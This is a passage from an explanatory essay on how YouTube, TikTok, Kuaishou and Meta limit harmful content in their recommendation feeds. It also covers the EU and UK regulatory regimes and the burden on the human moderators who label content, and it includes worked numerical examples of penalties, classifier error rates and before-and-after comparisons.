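| Meta | Ranks probable violations lower | Penalty | None |
| Kuaishou | Lowers the reward for content-farm videos once they exceed a set share | Penalty with a threshold | Yes |

### YouTube and TikTok

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a fake miracle cure. These videos stay on the site and can still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

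The human judgements behind this policy come from outside evaluators who follow public guidelines. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* distinguishes them from the reviewers who remove violations, so their ratings are not moderator labels in the strict sense. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, a video receives up to nine opinions, and certified experts such as doctors assess some topics. If each evaluator were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of nine would be right 90% of the time. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus to assess hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and these models effectively serve as cost models.

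Between January and autumn 2019, the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. YouTube had extended the policy to every market by March 2021. The 70% figure is now old, and it doesn't show how much borderline viewing remained. YouTube also didn't explain how it identified the videos it counted. If it used the same models that demote borderline videos, the figure leaves out every one the models failed to recognise.

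Engage Web's *What is “borderline” content on YouTube?*, a marketing firm's summary of a post by YouTube, reports that borderline views from recommendations had fallen below 1% and that YouTube's goal was below 0.5%. This goal resembles the limit $d$ in a constrained problem, but YouTube has not described any training that enforces it. Its automatic search for ranking weights could enforce it, but the company hasn't disclosed whether borderline viewing is among the measures the search protects.

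TikTok relied more on filters, according to TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021). The company tried not to recommend some kinds of video that its rules allowed but that might not suit a general audience. Its safety team also reviewed videos as they became popular, so human review went to the videos where a mistake would reach the most people.

TikTok's feed did not show two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. The company was also testing ways to break up runs of videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, which it thought could be harmful together even when each video was fine by itself. A rule like this depends on what the user has just watched, so it works like a shield. It can prevent harm that a label on a single video doesn't record, but TikTok gave no test results.

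### Kuaishou's penalty on content farms

Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to hold down a whole class of content. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a problem with content farms, accounts that mostly post reused and re-cut videos of uneven quality. Without a filter on its output, OneRec showed many more of these videos than the company wanted. Kuaishou therefore chose a target share $f$. When content-farm videos exceed that share, training multiplies their reward by a constant:

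$$r'_i = \alpha\, r_i, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Exposure to content farms fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. This is evidence that a live recommender trained by reinforcement learning can reduce one class of content with little loss of engagement.

Kuaishou's rule is still a penalty, because $\alpha$ is fixed. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising while the share was above $f$, but Kuaishou's rule does not strengthen the penalty if the first reduction is too small. If content farms had 30% of views and the target was 20%, a fall of 9.59% would leave them at about 27%. The company published neither its target nor the share it reached.

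The rule may also fail for the users who see the most of this content. OneRec scores a user's candidates relative to one another. To compute $A_i$, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, the same formula Meta's researchers used to train a moderation model.

Suppose that four candidates have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5. If only the first comes from a content farm, its reward drops to 0.4, which is now the group average. Its $A_i$ falls from 1.34 to 0, so training stops making it more likely. But if all four come from content farms, every reward halves, and so do the mean and the standard deviation. Each $A_i$ is unchanged, so the penalty has no effect. A user whose candidates are nearly all of the unwanted kind therefore gets almost no protection. To limit harm this way, an operator could subtract a cost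 after the scaling or add harmless videos to the group.

Content farms are also a quality issue, and Kuaishou doesn't say whether people or software identify them. None of the live recommenders described so far is trained with a limit on harm labelled by moderators. A platform may do this privately, but the public evidence shows only the separate parts. YouTube uses human judgements to train a classifier, and Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning to suppress a class of videos.

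### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta had been demoting posts that its systems predicted might break its rules. In January 2025, it announced that it would end most of these demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. It also ended its fact-checking partnership in the United States and began waiting for user reports before acting on less serious violations. Meta said it made these changes because moderation had gone "too far" and was suppressing too much harmless content.

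The classifier described earlier shows why the complaint about demotions has a basis. It catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless views. In a million views with 1,000 violations, it flags 800 violations and 9,990 harmless views, so about 93% of the demotions are mistakes. If a stricter threshold made half of the flags correct but caught only 300 violations, wrongful demotions would fall by 97%, from 9,990 to 300, but violations that escape demotion would rise from 200 to 700.

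That exchange may be reasonable for mild insults but a poor one for credible threats. Meta kept automated detection for illegal and severe material, which partly reflects this difference. Besides setting a stricter threshold, Meta could have responded to over-enforcement by improving its classifier, which would reduce both kinds of mistake.

### Two reports on the aftermath

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stronger action against online abuse, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress before and after the change. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that abuse of politicians tripled. According to the article's summary line, hateful comments also quadrupled, while the URL of CCDH's own post refers to violent threats. These are different categories, so the fourfold increase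 should not be used as a measure of abuse in general.

A threefold rise is large, but a comparison of two periods can't show what would have happened under the old rules. January 2025 also brought a new Congress and a new president. One remedy is to compare the change with the change somewhere that kept its rules:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\text{Facebook after} / \text{Facebook before}}{\text{comparison after} / \text{comparison before}}$$

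If abuse of the same politicians had doubled on another platform over the same months, the estimated effect would be $3/2$, or a 50% increase. The comparison works only if the two platforms would otherwise have followed the same trend.

If CCDH gathered both sets of comments in 2026, moderators had had longer to remove the older ones. Suppose Facebook eventually removes half of all abusive comments but takes a year to do it. The earlier period would then appear to contain half as much abuse as the recent one, even if people had been equally abusive in both. The number of abusive comments can also triple because people comment three times as often, so the abusive share is a better measure than the count. Because these comments appeared under politicians' posts, they are evidence about removal and how people behave, but only indirect evidence about what the feed recommends.

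The Nexus Project, a group that works against antisemitism, tested recommendations more directly. *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the group's researchers opened several new Instagram accounts. On one, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After the researchers watched antisemitic videos on an account for less than an hour, nearly every post in its feed was antisemitic, and more than half of that content came from verified accounts. Harrison Dupré found similar material when she searched from her own decoy account, and her feed contained even more when she returned the next day.

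The search result is informative because "synagogue" is a neutral word and the account was new. The feed result shows only how Instagram responds to a person who keeps watching antisemitic videos, not how many people have such feeds. The comparison doesn't identify the effect of the January 2025 change, because nobody ran the same test with new accounts beforehand.

Meta replied that the report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. Consistent prevalence would not contradict what the researchers saw. If one user in 10,000 had a feed that was 90% antisemitic, and everyone viewed equally many posts, those users would add only 0.009 percentage points to the platform's average. Their feeds would far exceed a per-user limit but have little effect on whether the platform met a limit on the average. Prevalence also counts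 only what the current rules prohibit, so it excludes content that Meta began allowing in January 2025. Meta could make a fairer comparison by having reviewers label random views from before and after the change under both sets of rules.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services, including those from algorithms. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The companies must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, and offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual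 turnover.

Enforcement has led to orders and disputes about design, but it has not set a permitted rate of harm. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first decision finding a breach, fining X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay and the personalised recommender. Other companies have disputed whether the strictest rules apply to them. Zalando and Amazon lost in the EU's General Court and appealed, and the pornography site Stripchat lost in October 2026. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms in August 2026.

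A feed without profiling limits how a platform uses personal data, but it does not necessarily contain less harm than the default, as Facebook's tests of chronological feeds showed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) to present the feed options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. While a user has the feed without profiling switched on, the platform should stop collecting personal data to profile them. This complicates limiting each person's exposure to harm, which requires a running total of what that person has seen. An operator would have to keep that record to a minimum and show that it serves safety and not personalisation.

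### Ofcom and content awaiting review

Britain's Online Safety Act also requires companies to assess and reduce risks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends measures in its codes of practice. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) explains that companies may choose other measures, but a company that follows a code counts as complying with the duties that code covers. Companies therefore have a strong reason to adopt the recommended measures.

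One of these measures applies directly to recommenders. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed that platforms should not recommend material that shows signs of being illegal "unless and until it has been reviewed". On November 16, 2026, the government sent Parliament a final package. It amends four codes and adds a fifth, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Ofcom's proposal referred to users in general, but the minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), describes the recommender measure as protecting child users from suspected illegal content while a platform assesses it.

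The measure isn't yet in force and can't apply before early 2027. Parliament has 40 days to object, not counting long breaks such as the Christmas recess, and the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes. The measure is a filter that holds videos back until review, with no allowance for a small share of violations.

The main uncertainty is how suspicious a video must look before a platform withholds it. If a platform withholds everything with a 2% chance of being illegal, 98 of every 100 videos it withholds are legal. At a 50% chance, half are legal, but the feed still shows many illegal videos that looked less suspicious. Smith (2025), a lawyer who writes about internet law, criticises Ofcom's wider proposals for automated detection on similar grounds in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*. Ofcom describes the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations but sets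 no concrete parameters for the technology. Smith argues that people must be able to foresee whether a platform will suppress their posts. He adds that software usually lacks the context from outside the platform that can distinguish a crime from an innocent remark.

Ofcom has also decided that some services should prepare for crises in which illegal content surges. A company has to judge for itself when an increase is "significant". Neither the Digital Services Act nor the Online Safety Act sets a maximum violating-view rate.

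Pressure on recommenders has grown anyway. *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom increased its supervision of both companies in May after they declined to make significant changes to the recommenders that choose children's content. In November, the chair of a House of Lords committee cited an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after new duties took effect (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). This finding also compares two periods, so it doesn't show why exposure stayed about the same. Exposure might have risen without the duties, or companies might have done little to meet them.

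### Company, regulator or user?

A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company does not determine what is borderline and relies on evaluators instead. Evaluators do rate the videos, but they follow Google's guidelines and don't decide how often the feed may show videos with bad ratings. Asking a panel of people for labels therefore leaves most of the choice with the company.

There are practical reasons to let a company set the limit itself. It knows its catalogue, can measure what a stricter limit would exclude, and can respond to a new kind of fraud within days. But it can loosen the limit just as quickly. Meta changed its rules for billions of people with one announcement, and most users can't see whether a feed demotes a post. A company acting in its own interest also has reason to reduce harm only when doing so keeps people using the service, which may leave out harm to people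 who don't use it.

A legal cap on the violating-view rate would at least be public, but a company could exceed it just by training its reviewers to catch more violations, since that raises the measured rate. The cap would therefore reward companies for overlooking violations, unless someone independent measured the rate.

Governments also have less authority over lawful speech than over crime, and the free-expression case against government limits is strongest there. A state that tells a company how much legal but unpleasant material it may recommend influences which opinions people encounter, and a cautious company will suppress more than the law requires. Automated mistakes harm people who have broken no rule and may never learn why they lost their audience. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists over-removal among critics' main complaints about the British law, alongside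 its effects on small forums and on privacy.

The argument for safety limits starts from the fact that nobody has a right to appear in a stranger's feed. YouTube defended its borderline policy by pointing out that it limits recommendations but leaves the videos online. The people who see a harmful recommendation did not ask for it, and some of them are children. According to Smith, supporters of the British law think Ofcom has been too slow and too cautious. Delay also harms people, and they are harder to identify than a creator whose video lost its audience.

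Distribution can nevertheless matter as much as availability. A video that the platform doesn't recommend may have almost no viewers, so demoting it on weak suspicion is still a serious interference. The safety argument is therefore clearer for holding back dangerous material during a short, urgent review than for demoting lawful material indefinitely.

Users could set some of the limits themselves. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) describes a draft Ofcom code that recommends controls for excluding certain content from a feed, blurring it or attaching an alert. In a constrained recommender, each user would choose a limit $d_u$ for each kind of content. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could set it to zero for dieting videos, while a nutrition student could leave it high. Personal limits would account for differences in what people can tolerate better than any platform-wide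 limit.

Personal limits fail when the content harms other people. A person who enjoys antisemitic videos would choose a high limit, and the people those videos attack would have no say. Children need defaults chosen by adults, and the British government intends to go further and bar under-16s from social media.

The most defensible way to set the limits is to divide the decision by kind of harm. Legislators should define what is illegal, and regulators should require a platform to publish its limits and let independent reviewers label a random sample of views. Adults should be able to tighten or relax the limits on lawful material that mainly affects them. The company would still set the remaining limits, but outsiders could see them, object to them and check whether the feed stayed within them.

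### The people who do the labelling

All of these arrangements depend on people, often contractors, who watch the material first. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Has A Massive Child Exploitation Problem* drew on interviews with ten current and former raters who trained YouTube's search software around 2017. They described the guidelines as confusing and inadequate. Ten interviews can't show how common the problem was, but unclear instructions lead raters to make the same mistakes, which collecting more labels does not correct.

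Moderation can also harm the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Meta has since handed much of its content reviewing to AI.

How an operator selects videos for review strongly affects what reviewers see. At ten seconds a video, an eight-hour shift without breaks covers 2,880 videos. If 60% of the videos in a review queue break the rules, the reviewer watches 1,728 violations in a day. In a random audit of a feed with a violating-view rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would see about three. Reviewing the queue finds far more harmful videos but is much harder on the reviewer.

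A stricter limit on viewers' exposure to harmful videos can therefore increase reviewers' exposure, which the usual safety cost does not count. An operator could also limit how many severe videos each reviewer sees in a week, and blur images or mute sound until the reviewer needs them. Software could remove exact copies of known violations without anyone watching them. Reviewers would then have more time for unfamiliar and disputed cases, where their judgement adds the most. They would need enough time on each case to apply the rules properly.
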